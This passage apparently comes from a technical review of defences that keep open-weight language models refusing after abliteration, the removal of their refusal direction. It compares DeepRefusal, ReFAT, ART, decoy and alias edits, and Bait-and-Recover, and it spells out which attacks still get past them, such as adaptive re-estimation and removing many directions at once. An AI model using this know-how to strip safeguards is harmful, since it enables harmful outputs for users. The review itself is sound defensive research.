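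Before training starts, they estimate the refusal direction r once. They choose the candidate that best meets two conditions: adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. During training, they select each layer with probability p, and then each token within that layer with the same probability. Where they have selected both, they remove the direction:

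h′ = h − Q M (h · r) r.

Here h is the activation. Q is drawn for each layer and M for each token, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p at 0.5, the refusal direction is removed at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token (0.5 × 0.5), in a pattern that keeps changing. Because any layer may lose the refusal signal, the training favours a model whose later layers can restore it.

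The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, calculated on the damaged activations:

L = −Σ log P(next token of the desired reply | request, reply so far, damaged activations).

The loss is low when the damaged model gives a high probability to each token of the reply the developer wants. For a harmful request, that reply is a refusal.

The training data contain 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless conversations and 500 further examples meant to limit over-refusal. In some of the harmful examples, the reply begins with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. These teach the model to stop partway, which protects it from prefilling, the attack that writes the opening of the reply. Xie and colleagues give them a weight of 0.2:

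total loss = 0.2 × (loss on refusals after a harmful opening) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary replies).

Training takes about 45 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

DeepRefusal was tested on four models. For three of them, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when the attacker removed the refusal direction. The "old direction" was estimated on the model before the defence was applied, and the "new direction" on the model under attack.

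| Model | Undefended | Extra refusal training, new direction | DeepRefusal, old direction | DeepRefusal, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The attack on the fourth model, Mistral 7B, used only a refusal direction taken from a version of the model with extra refusal training. DeepRefusal cut that attack's success rate from 94.8 per cent to zero, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker estimated the direction from the defended model itself.

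These results are very strong for Llama 3 and Gemma. The defence was weaker on Llama 2, where ablating the old refusal direction had no effect but ablating a new one bypassed refusal on more than a third of requests. Testing only the old direction would have made the defence look perfect on that model.

Abu Shairah and colleagues left open whether extra refusals alone explain their result. The column for extra refusal training also helps answer this, because it shows models that Xie and colleagues trained on the same data without the harmful openings or the damage. In Llama 2 7B, those ordinary refusals lowered the attack's success by only 17 points, whereas Abu Shairah and colleagues' extended refusals raised the same model's refusal rate after abliteration from 21 to 93 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different requests and data, but it suggests that extra refusals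 alone don't explain the result.

DeepRefusal barely affects test scores but lowers conversation quality more clearly. Llama 3 8B fell from 63.8 to 63.6 on MMLU and from 75.4 to 72.4 on GSM8K. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates replies out of ten, it fell from 6.89 to 5.94, lower than with any of the four other forms of training that Xie and colleagues tried on that model. The other three models lost 0.4 to 0.9 points. Ordinary refusal training also lowered these scores, so the random damage caused only part of the fall.

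### What the randomness adds

Xie and colleagues varied p, the probability of removing the refusal direction, on Llama 3 8B. At p = 0 they never remove it, so the model trains on the chosen data, including the harmful openings, without damage. At p = 1 they remove it everywhere, every time, so the damage is a fixed perturbation.

| p | Share of points damaged | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests declined (%) |
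|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The second column is p squared. The 3.3 per cent at p = 0.5 differs from the 0.2 per cent in the main results for the same setting, presumably because the figures come from separate runs.

Fixed damage protects against the attack at least as well as random damage, but random damage leaves the model more usable. On 200 harmless requests chosen to provoke over-refusal, the model refuses half at p = 1 and 28.5 per cent at p = 0.5. One likely reason is that at p = 1 the model trains only in the damaged state. In normal use its original refusal signal returns and adds to whatever it has learned to do without that signal, which may make it too quick to refuse. Random damage exposes the model to a mixture of states closer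 to normal use.

The protection also has a sharp threshold. Damage at 9 per cent of points has almost no effect on the attack, while damage at 25 per cent nearly stops it. A developer who used a slightly lower setting could get most of the over-refusal and hardly any of the protection. Xie and colleagues ran this experiment on only one model, so the threshold may differ for others.

In this method, a developer who wants protection from both abliteration and prefilling needs both the damage, which stops abliteration, and the harmful openings in the chosen data, which protect against prefilling. With the damage but without the openings, removing the refusal direction succeeded on none of the requests, while prefilling succeeded on 83.7 per cent. With the openings but without the damage, prefilling succeeded on only 3 per cent, while removing the refusal direction succeeded on 77.7 per cent.

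Xie and colleagues fixed the direction in advance, even though a model's refusal direction may move as the model changes during training. They first tried updating the direction as they went, but the updated directions were unstable and often failed to both produce refusals when added and prevent them when removed. Removing such a direction would teach the model little about refusal and might damage unrelated abilities. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded on 75.8 per cent of requests when they recalculated the direction during training, and on 77.4 per cent when they used a separate direction for each layer. ReFAT does both, and its inventors reported that it worked.

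### Searching for the worst damage

Random damage may miss a model's weakest point. Adversarial training looks for that point at each step and trains the model to withstand an attack there. When the search takes place among the model's activations instead of its inputs, the method is called latent adversarial training, or LAT. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x, δ, y) ].

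L is the loss on the desired reply y to request x when the developer adds the disturbance δ to the activations, and ε limits the size of δ. The inner search finds the δ that makes the desired reply least likely. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives that reply despite the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, which searches for disturbances of the residual stream that push the model towards a particular harmful answer.

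LAT does not seem to protect against abliteration. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one trained with untargeted LAT, and one trained with disturbances to the encoding of the input text (embedding-space training). After each version's own refusal direction was removed, the LAT model refused 16.9 per cent of 520 harmful requests, the original 20.4 per cent and the embedding-space model 38.1 per cent. The margins of error for the LAT model and the original overlap, so LAT may have made no difference rather than weakened refusal.

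The researchers had expected the noise to scatter the refusal signal. They took the differences between the activations on harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the variation lay along a single axis. The main axis accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the LAT model, 49 per cent in the original and 44 per cent in the embedding-space model. Less refusal survived where the signal was more concentrated. The idea behind extended refusals would predict this, but three versions of one model are thin evidence. The direction from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three versions. However, the LAT model resisted the original model's direction better than the original did.

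Xie and colleagues found a similar result with targeted LAT on Llama 3 8B, where the attack succeeded on 91.0 per cent of requests, compared with 92.5 per cent without the defence. LAT prepares a model for disturbances up to a set size, while abliteration removes the whole component along the refusal direction, however large it is. This difference may partly explain the result.

### Using the refusal direction as the worst case

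*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT, a method that avoids searching for the worst attack during training. It removes the model's current refusal direction and treats this as the worst an attacker could do.

They focused mainly on jailbreak prompts. The team studied four kinds of jailbreak on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Arditi and colleagues had examined a single jailbreak string. They found that all four kinds moved activations away from refusal along roughly this direction. When the team restored the component along the direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. A model that could refuse without the direction should therefore resist many jailbreaks as well as abliteration.

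To check that removing the direction is close to the worst case, they compared disturbances along it with 99 random disturbances of the same size. Those along the directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. This is a weak test, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely have much to do with refusal. A deliberate search might find a more damaging disturbance.

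The ReFAT loss has three parts:

L = −½ log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)
  −½ log P(refusal | harmful request, activations intact)
  −log P(answer | harmless request, activations intact).

In a setting like the one in DeepRefusal, the method removes the refusal direction with probability 0.5 while the model trains on harmful requests, and leaves the activations on harmless requests unchanged. It re-estimates the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The training set has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless requests that sound risky.

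With the defence, removing the direction from Llama 3 8B succeeded on 10.4 per cent of 400 harmful requests, down from 53.3 per cent without it. The success rate fell from 85.6 to 21.1 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 92.8 to 18.8 per cent for Gemma 7B. Yu and colleagues also trained the same models on the same data without removing the direction during training, a comparison missing from the work on extended refusals. The attack then succeeded on 50.8 per cent of requests for Llama 3, 70.0 per cent for Mistral and 44.2 per cent for Gemma. Almost all the protection in Llama 3 therefore came from removing the direction during training, while more than half of it in Gemma came from the extra refusals. MMLU scores changed by less than a point, and only Mistral became noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sounded risky.

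The shortcut means ReFAT needs little extra computation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it needs about 50 per cent more forward passes (runs of the model) and no more backward passes (which calculate how to change each weight), while LAT needs about 11 times as many of each. Yu and colleagues also tested a released LAT version of Llama 3 8B. Their attack succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time, which adds a third team's evidence that LAT offers little protection here.

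These results are hard to reconcile with those of Xie and colleagues, who found that recalculated directions and separate directions for each layer both failed. Yu and colleagues may have given ReFAT an easier test, which would explain part of the difference. Their attack succeeded on only 53.3 per cent of requests with the undefended Llama 3 8B, against 92.5 per cent for Xie and colleagues' attack. Something besides the choice of direction also seems to have gone wrong in the failed run with recalculated directions. Its training included the harmful openings, yet prefilling succeeded on 76.2 per cent of requests, compared with 3 per cent for a model trained on the same openings without any damage. The version with a separate direction for each layer kept its resistance to prefilling, so its failure against abliteration is better evidence against ReFAT's design. ReFAT also did poorly in an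 outside test by Brugere and colleagues, scoring below the undefended version on five of the eight models.

### Abliterating the model during training

ReFAT only imitates abliteration, by removing a direction from the activations. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) present in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applies abliteration itself. They had found that abliteration gets past two defences built against harmful fine-tuning: TAR, which Qi and colleagues retested, and SEAM, which tries to make harmful retraining ruin the model. They designed ART partly as an addition to such defences.

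ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer of the model in its current state. It simulates abliteration with each one and keeps the edited copy that makes harmful answers most likely. Then it adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy becomes less likely to give those answers. In simplified form, the loss is

L = −log CE(edited model, harmful answer) + 2 × CE(original model, safe response).

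Cross-entropy (CE) is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The first term therefore falls as the edited model becomes less likely to produce the harmful answer, and the second keeps the unedited model producing safe responses. To save computation, ART calculates the change that would improve the edited weights and applies it to the original ones. It also searches for the worst layer only once every ten steps.

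The main results come from Gemma 3 1B, a small model, and harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection. The table shows how often abliteration succeeded and how often each model declined harmless requests before any attack.

| Gemma 3 1B | Attack success without ART (%) | Attack success with ART (%) | Harmless requests declined without ART (%) | Harmless requests declined with ART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
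| No other defence | 93 | 49 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| SEAM | 80 | 64 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| TAR | 76 | 55 | 13.5 | 5.0 |

These improvements are much smaller than those reported for DeepRefusal, but the test was harsher. Kuo and colleagues tried dozens of versions of the edit on each model and counted a request as answered if any version produced a harmful answer. This reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep many edited copies and try them all, but overstates the danger from a single uploaded model, which contains only one version of the edit.

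On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 99 to 65 per cent. It did not reduce the success of harmful fine-tuning, which was 76.6 per cent without ART and 76.8 per cent with it. When Kuo and colleagues added ART to a model that already had TAR, harmful fine-tuning succeeded on 43 per cent of requests and abliteration on 67 per cent, so the combination gives some protection from both.

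ART protected both models against abliteration better alone than on top of SEAM or TAR. With Gemma, abliteration succeeded on 49 per cent of requests with ART alone, 55 per cent with TAR added and 64 per cent with SEAM added. With Llama, the figures were 65, 67 and 78 per cent. Developers can layer ART onto other safeguards, as Kuo and colleagues say, but they give up some resistance to abliteration in return for resistance to retraining.

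The loss may also explain a flaw that Brugere and colleagues noticed in ART models, which sometimes fail to answer harmless requests directly. When asked how to write a controversial headline for a blog, one replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. ART trains its edited copy only to avoid the harmful answer, whereas ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the damaged model to refuse. A vague reply is one way to avoid the harmful answer, and this vagueness may carry over to harmless requests. Kuo and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests by looking for stock phrases, which would miss many evasive replies, so the 11 per cent in the table may be too low.

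### Does the protection depend on the direction used in training?

Brugere and colleagues object that after a model is trained to refuse without one estimated direction, harmful and harmless requests are still just as easy to tell apart inside the model. An attacker can still find another direction to remove, so the training may protect only against the removal of directions it covered.

The clearest evidence for this is DeepRefusal's result on Llama 2. After training, removing the direction that Xie and colleagues had first estimated no longer affected the model, but it answered 37 per cent of requests when they estimated a new direction and removed that instead. ReFAT has a related weakness, as some jailbreak prompts still worked on Yu and colleagues' defended Llama 3 when the prompts led it to reply in Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggested that the instructions used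 to estimate the direction were too narrow, and recommended a more varied set.

Each method has some answer to the objection. ReFAT and ART keep estimating the direction as the model changes, and ART also chooses the most damaging layer. Extended refusals don't depend on an estimated direction, because the method changes only the text. Abu Shairah and colleagues also found that, across all the candidate directions they tried on their defended models, those that reduced refusals more also tended to reduce general ability more. But Brugere and colleagues point out that this test still relied on the difference in means. If a longer refusal moves the decision to a later point in the reply, the usual estimate may be taken at the wrong point.

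Xie and colleagues answered this objection most directly, by attacking DeepRefusal with directions found in other ways. Two came from the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues described, one perpendicular to the usual direction and the other chosen to work independently of it. The third came from a classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Against the undefended Llama 3 8B, the three attacks succeeded on 90.6, 46.8 and 66.9 per cent of requests. Against DeepRefusal, they succeeded on 0, 0 and 1.3 per cent. Training against one direction can therefore protect a model from others, at least for this model and the directions tried. But Llama 3 8B was one of the two models on which a newly estimated direction had already failed, so the same test on Llama 2 7B, where the defence had partly failed, would have been more informative.

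An attacker can sometimes do better with a direction estimated on the original model than with a new estimate. Xie and colleagues also tested Representation Rerouting, a defence that diverts the activations produced by harmful requests, on Llama 3 8B. Removing a direction estimated on the defended model succeeded on 1.2 per cent of requests, while removing the one from the original model succeeded on 48 per cent. The defence apparently disturbed the activations enough to spoil the new estimate but left the old refusal signal in use. An attacker who has both versions of a model can try both directions, so a defence has to withstand both.

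The researchers who developed extended refusal, DeepRefusal, ReFAT and ART also did not repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much the protection varied, as Brugere and colleagues point out in their survey. Brugere and colleagues have since included ReFAT and ART in a joint test of defences, but not extended refusal or DeepRefusal, which had the lowest reported attack success.

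## Can the attacker be made to remove the wrong direction?

Three defences from 2026 deliberately spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, which Representation Rerouting seems to have done by accident. They leave refusal in place and change what an attacker measures, so abliteration removes the wrong direction. Two edit the weights directly, which takes far less computation than retraining a model. The third trains adapters (small sets of added weights) that the developer then merges into the model.

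### A decoy at right angles

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO; Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) builds a false signal out of neurons that the model hardly uses. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's input weights determine which pattern in the residual stream activates it, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the stream.

DDO first estimates the refusal direction r at each chosen layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. It then picks the neurons with the smallest output weights, since the model loses little if they change. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron in each of nine layers was enough. DDO points the neuron's input weights along r, so that the neuron measures a, the strength of the refusal signal reaching it. It points the output weights along a decoy direction u, perpendicular to r. The neuron then adds

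s β a² σ(βa) u

to the residual stream. The constants s and β control the size of the decoy and how sharply it switches on. The function σ is close to 0 when its input is very negative and close to 1 when it is very positive. A negative a therefore produces almost nothing, while a large positive a produces roughly sβa². Harmful requests have a high a, so they trigger a large decoy, and doubling the refusal signal roughly quadruples it.

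In the two-number model, where harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), suppose a decoy neuron adds the square of the first number to the second. Ignoring variation within each group, harmful requests now average (4, 17) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference in means is (3, 15), so an attacker who removes that direction removes mostly the decoy.

### Choosing the decoy direction

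Decoys in random directions barely work. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they lowered the attack's success rate only from 85.1 to 72.3 per cent. DDO therefore adjusts the decoy directions by gradient descent, with all the original weights frozen, to minimise a loss with four parts:

L = λ₁ L_refuse + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_confusion + λ₄ L_first-word.

- L_refuse is high when the defended model gives a low probability to a refusal of a harmful request.
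- L_retain is the KL divergence between the defended and original models on harmless requests. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another.
- L_confusion simulates the attack. It estimates the difference in means on the defended model, removes it, and measures the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after.
- L_first-word is zero if the model's top score for an opening such as "Sorry" is at least as high as its top score for one such as "Sure". Otherwise it equals the gap between them.

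Without the last part, the optimisation could settle on replies that begin "Sure, I'd be happy to" and turn into a refusal halfway through. This is a risk because a model that has started to comply may carry on. Muhamed and colleagues found that removing the second, third or fourth part made attacks more successful. Attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 1.8 per cent with the full loss, 22.4 per cent without L_retain, 41.8 per cent without L_first-word and 43.2 per cent without L_confusion.

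One run of DDO takes about two minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. The trained defences in the same study took between one and 15 hours, so the paper reports that DDO is 30 to 450 times faster, comparing single runs. For each of the main models, the team tried 30 configurations of DDO, which would take about an hour in total. Outside the Llama-3 family, it tried three to five configurations of each rival. When all these runs are counted, DDO is still faster, but by a smaller factor.

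The search matters because DDO needs different settings for different models. A developer can overwrite the chosen neurons' weights with the decoy or add the decoy to them. On GLM-4-9B, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time after overwriting and 48 per cent after adding. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 42 per cent and zero. Overwriting left Gemma-2-9B unable to produce coherent text. Muhamed and colleagues found no rule that predicts which method will work better, so a developer has to test both. The decoys' position matters too, since placing them among the layers that produce refusal, instead of before those layers, lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 93 to 68 per cent without any attack.

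### Results across model families

The standard attack re-estimates the refusal direction on each defended model. DDO kept the attack's success rate below 10 per cent on all six main model families (Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the five below). Success rates are percentages of harmful requests, averaged over three automated judges.

| Model | Undefended | Representation Rerouting | ReFAT | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
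| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 52.9 | 2.0 |

DDO is the only defence in the table that worked on every model. When the team applied it to seven more models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 1 to 8 per cent of requests.

A model may answer few harmful requests after the attack because the attack damaged its replies, not because it refused. The Yi model with Representation Rerouting answered 50 per cent of harmful requests when asked directly and none after the attack. Its replies were probably damaged, since removing a refusal direction should not make a model safer.

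The Mistral result for DDO raises a similar doubt. Before any attack, the defence cut the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 58 to 18 per cent, yet the share judged harmful also fell, from 41 to 6 per cent. Many replies to harmful requests must therefore have been neither plain refusals nor answers. They may be refusals in unusual words, but they could also be garbled, because the decoy is strongest on harmful requests and might disrupt only those replies. The study's quality tests would miss this because they use harmless requests. Measuring the coherence and directness of replies to harmful requests, as Brugere and colleagues do, would distinguish the two explanations, but their joint test did not include DDO.

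On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DDO lowered the MMLU score from 68.1 to 66.8 per cent and the MT-Bench conversation rating from 7.89 to 7.38 out of ten. The share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model fully answered fell from 94.8 to 91.6 per cent. Muhamed and colleagues reversed this drop with the same operation that abliteration uses. They estimated a direction from harmless requests that the model wrongly refused and edited the weights to remove it, which raised the share to 99.2 per cent.

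### Stronger attacks

The team tested two stronger attacks, but only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One used the automated tool Heretic. In the other, which was adaptive, the attacker removes the estimated direction, estimates again from what remains, and repeats this for up to eight rounds. RepBend, the strongest competing defence, retrains a model to change how it represents harmful requests.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Standard attack (%) | Heretic (%) | Adaptive attack, highest round (%) | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered (%) |
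|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 | 94.8 |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO, one decoy per layer | 1.8 | 18.0 | not reported | 91.6 |
| DDO, eight groups of decoys | 0.1 | 22.7 | 65 | 94.0 |

DDO's three headline results come from two models. The version with one decoy per layer produced the 1.8 and 18 per cent figures, and the version with eight groups produced the 65 per cent figure. A third, separately tuned version reached 75 per cent under the adaptive attack.

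Against Heretic, DDO does far better than ReFAT and somewhat better than Representation Rerouting, but RepBend almost stops it. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that retraining spreads refusal across many weights, whereas a direct edit is easier to locate and undo.

The adaptive attack leaves little of the protection. The attacker removes the decoy in the first round and finds more and more of the real signal in later rounds. By the fifth round, the attack success rate against DDO is 65 per cent, only eight points below the undefended model's worst result of 73 per cent, which the attack reaches after one round. The attack does reduce quality more on the DDO model, which scores 6.17 on MT-Bench at that point, compared with 7.47 for the undefended model after its one round. The extra rounds add little time, as all eight take 15 to 20 minutes.

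An attacker can also remove many directions at once. With one decoy per layer, the attack's success rate rose with the number of directions removed until it reached 79 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on the undefended model. The eight groups are meant to counter this. Each group responds to a slightly different version of the refusal signal, so the decoys create several strong false directions instead of one, though each is weaker. If B is the total strength available, the k-th strongest false direction can have a strength of at most B/√k.

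There is little evidence that extra groups help. Going from one group to four lowered the success rate of a many-direction attack only from 5 to 2 per cent, and raised that of a single-direction attack from 10 to 27 per cent. In a separate test against a DDO model with one group, the same many-direction attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the first test. The paper does not explain the difference.

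Two other attacks gained less. Using more requests to estimate the direction did not help. Success stayed between 6 and 12 per cent with anywhere from 32 to 1,024 requests of each kind, so the decoy biases the estimate instead of just making it noisy. Muhamed and colleagues also tried to find the decoy neurons and switch them off before attacking, which raised success to 17 per cent at most. However, the decoy neurons in the tested models have an unusual numerical signature that a search of the weights could reveal. The paper describes a way to hide this signature, but the tested models don't use it.

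### What the overlap bound proves

Muhamed and colleagues support DDO with a theorem about the angle between the direction that the attacker removes and the directions that really control refusal, which they call the refusal subspace. The overlap between the two is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if the removed direction lies inside the subspace. For an attacker who removes a single direction, the theorem is

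overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ − ρ).

Here σ is the strength of the decoy in the measured difference, ρ is the size of the rest of that difference, and ρ_R is the part of the rest that lies in the refusal subspace. The decoy must be stronger than the rest (σ > ρ) and perpendicular to the whole refusal subspace. DDO only approximates the second condition, because it makes the decoy perpendicular to one estimated refusal direction. If the attacker removes k directions, σ is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy.

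In the two-number example, the decoy contributes 15 to the difference and refusal contributes 3. The theorem's bound on the overlap is 3 ÷ (15 − 3) = 0.25, and the true overlap is 3 ÷ √(3² + 15²) ≈ 0.20, so the attacker has picked a direction nearly perpendicular to refusal.

Removing that direction nevertheless gives

(4, 17) → (0.58, −0.12) and (1, 2) → (0.58, −0.12).

The two averages coincide, the first number is far below the refusal threshold of 2.5, and the example model stops refusing.

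The overlap is small, but the activation is now long. Removing a direction d of length one lowers the refusal signal in an activation x by (x · d)(d · r). The decoy makes the second factor small and the first one large. For the gap Δ between the two averages, the attacker's direction is d = Δ/‖Δ‖, so the loss is

‖Δ‖ × (Δ · r)/‖Δ‖ = Δ · r,

which is the whole refusal gap. The decoy's strength cancels out. However large the decoy, removing the exact difference in means erases the average refusal signal at that layer.

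*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's activations, proves that when two groups have the same average, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear methods may still tell the groups apart. So if refusal survives the removal of the exact difference between the averages, it must depend on something other than a linear reading of that layer.

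The theorem therefore limits an angle but does not directly establish whether the model refuses. To connect the two, Muhamed and colleagues assume in an appendix that compliance rises by at most some constant times the overlap, and they describe the constant as a modelling assumption. The assumption fails in the two-number example, because a larger decoy pushes the overlap towards zero while the attack still removes every refusal.

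Their experiments also show that a small overlap isn't enough. The theorem doesn't require the decoy to grow with the square of the refusal signal, and a strong enough decoy that grows in proportion to the signal would meet the same conditions. But when the team built a proportional decoy, the attack succeeded on 92 per cent of requests.

Refusal might survive because real models have many layers. The attacker measures every direction on the intact model, but the edit changes what later layers receive. Suppose the edit removes the decoy at an early layer, so a later layer receives the original harmful average, (4, 1). Removing the same wrong direction there gives (3.65, −0.73). The first number stays above 2.5, so the model still refuses. The small overlap does protect refusal here, because the activation no longer contains the decoy that made it long. The squared decoy could also leave differences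 between individual requests that later layers can use, even where the averages coincide.

Whether either of these happens in a real model depends on how its layers interact, which the theorem doesn't cover. DDO's loss partly addresses this, since L_confusion penalises any change in the model's output under a simulated attack, whatever the angle. The case that refusal survives rests on this training and the measured attack results, and is strong for the standard attack but much weaker for attackers who estimate the direction repeatedly or remove many directions.

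### Random aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (AMRA), disguises the refusal signal instead of adding a decoy. Some of the matrices in each layer write to the residual stream and others read from it. AMRA finds the main direction r along which a writing matrix's outputs differ between harmful and harmless requests. It then edits the matrix so that an output y becomes

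y′ = y − (y · r) r + (y · r) a,

where a is a random vector with small entries, called an alias. The matrix now writes the same signal along the alias instead of along r. On some models, AMRA replaces several directions in this way.

The later layers were trained to respond to r, so on its own this edit would disrupt refusal. AMRA corrects every matrix that reads from the stream further on. It runs the model with and without the aliases and collects the two sets of activations, X_p and X_c. For each reading matrix W, it looks for a small correction that minimises

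‖X_p W_newᵀ − X_c Wᵀ‖²,

so that the corrected matrix produces from the disguised activations roughly what the original produced from the clean ones. In normal use the model should behave almost as before, and the edit adds nothing to the cost of running it.

An alias is still a direction, so an attacker who measures the edited model can in principle find it. Muhamed and colleagues tested a related defence that rotates the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and an attack that re-estimated the direction succeeded on 68 per cent of requests. AMRA may do better because it uses different aliases for different matrices, so no single direction matches them all, but Truong did not test this explanation separately.

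Truong reports refusal scores, where a higher score means more refusal, and estimates the direction again on each defended model.

| Model | Undefended, before attack | Undefended, after attack | AMRA, before attack | AMRA, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 10.24 | 7.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | 7.20 | −1.31 |

After abliteration, Llama scores 2.16 points higher with AMRA than without it, and Gemma scores 14.70 points higher. These gains are hard to interpret because the paper never defines the score. Gemma's score is still negative with AMRA, which Truong takes to mean that the attack partly succeeded. If so, the undefended Llama's score of 5.69 would mean that it largely withstood the attack, although other teams' attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on most requests. Truong's attack may have been weak on that model, in which case the 2.16-point gain is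 little evidence that AMRA would protect it against a stronger attack.

The paper also reports rates of harmful output, but these appear to describe the models before abliteration. The undefended Gemma has a harmful rate of only 2 per cent, which doesn't fit a model whose refusal score has fallen to −16. Truong therefore doesn't report how often an abliterated AMRA model gives harmful answers, though Brugere and colleagues measured low harm alongside the unresponsive replies that lowered AMRA's composite score.

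The loss of utility also differs sharply between the two models. On Llama, MMLU fell from 69.1 to 68.8 per cent and the mathematics test GSM8K from 70.2 to 68.8. On Gemma, MMLU fell from 74.1 to 69.3 and GSM8K from 56.2 to 33.6. Truong attributes the difference to Gemma's larger edit, which replaced four directions in each matrix, while Llama's replaced one.

### Hiding the signal in one layer and restoring it in the next

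*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence that uses pairs of neighbouring layers to distort an attacker's measurements. In the first layer of each pair, a bait adapter changes the residual stream so that harmful and harmless requests look more alike where the attacker measures them. In the second, a recovery adapter undoes the change before it affects the rest of the model. The developer trains the adapters for pairs that start on odd-numbered layers, merges them into the weights, and then trains those for pairs that start on even-numbered layers, so that the baits cover every middle-to-late layer.

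The training loss has three parts:

L = 2 L_separation + 0.5 L_recovery + 4 L_visibility.

L_separation measures how far apart the two kinds of request are after the bait, relative to their spread. L_recovery measures how much the stream still differs from the original after the second layer. L_visibility penalises a bait that changes the stream too little. If L_recovery were also used to adjust the bait, it would push the bait towards doing nothing, since no change is the easiest to undo. The method therefore uses L_recovery to adjust only the recovery adapter, and the other two parts to adjust only the bait.

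The test used Heretic to edit each model. To limit side effects, it counted only edits that kept the model's outputs on harmless requests within a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original outputs. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model still refused after the most effective such edit.

| Model | Undefended | Bait-and-Recover |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 60 |
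| Gemma-3-1B | 5 | 67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 82 |
| Average | 16.25 | 71.75 |

When the attacker could accept ten times as much change, the average fell to 54 for the defended models and 3.75 for the undefended ones. Scores on a version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, lost 3.9 points on a test of following instructions exactly.

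These numbers measure only refusals, not how harmful the remaining replies were. The bait specifically targets the difference-in-means estimate, and *Bait-and-Recover* doesn't test attacks that estimate the direction in another way. It also doesn't compare its defence with others. Even when the attack used the difference in means, the three smaller defended models were weakest when Heretic applied a single direction throughout the model instead of a different one at each layer.

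### What the attacker must lack

All three defences assume that the attacker has only the defended checkpoint and does not fine-tune it. Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker knows that DDO is in place, on the principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, but has no copy of the model from before the edit. AMRA also requires that the attacker not have the original weights. Truong says that developers should apply it before a model's first release, because anyone with those weights can abliterate them instead.

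The papers justify leaving out fine-tuning by pointing to what attackers usually do. Muhamed and colleagues argue that public abliteration tools, which need no training and little expertise, account for most tampering with open-weight models. They cite an audit that found more than 8,600 safety-modified checkpoints, over half of them in a format suited to home computers. *Bait-and-Recover* adds that fine-tuning takes much more computing power than abliteration, and that careless fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. It also concedes that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples is enough to undo safety training.

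That concession weakens the argument, because most users download a copy that someone else has already modified. Once one person fine-tunes the model and uploads the result, a defence that stops the common tools fails for all of those users.

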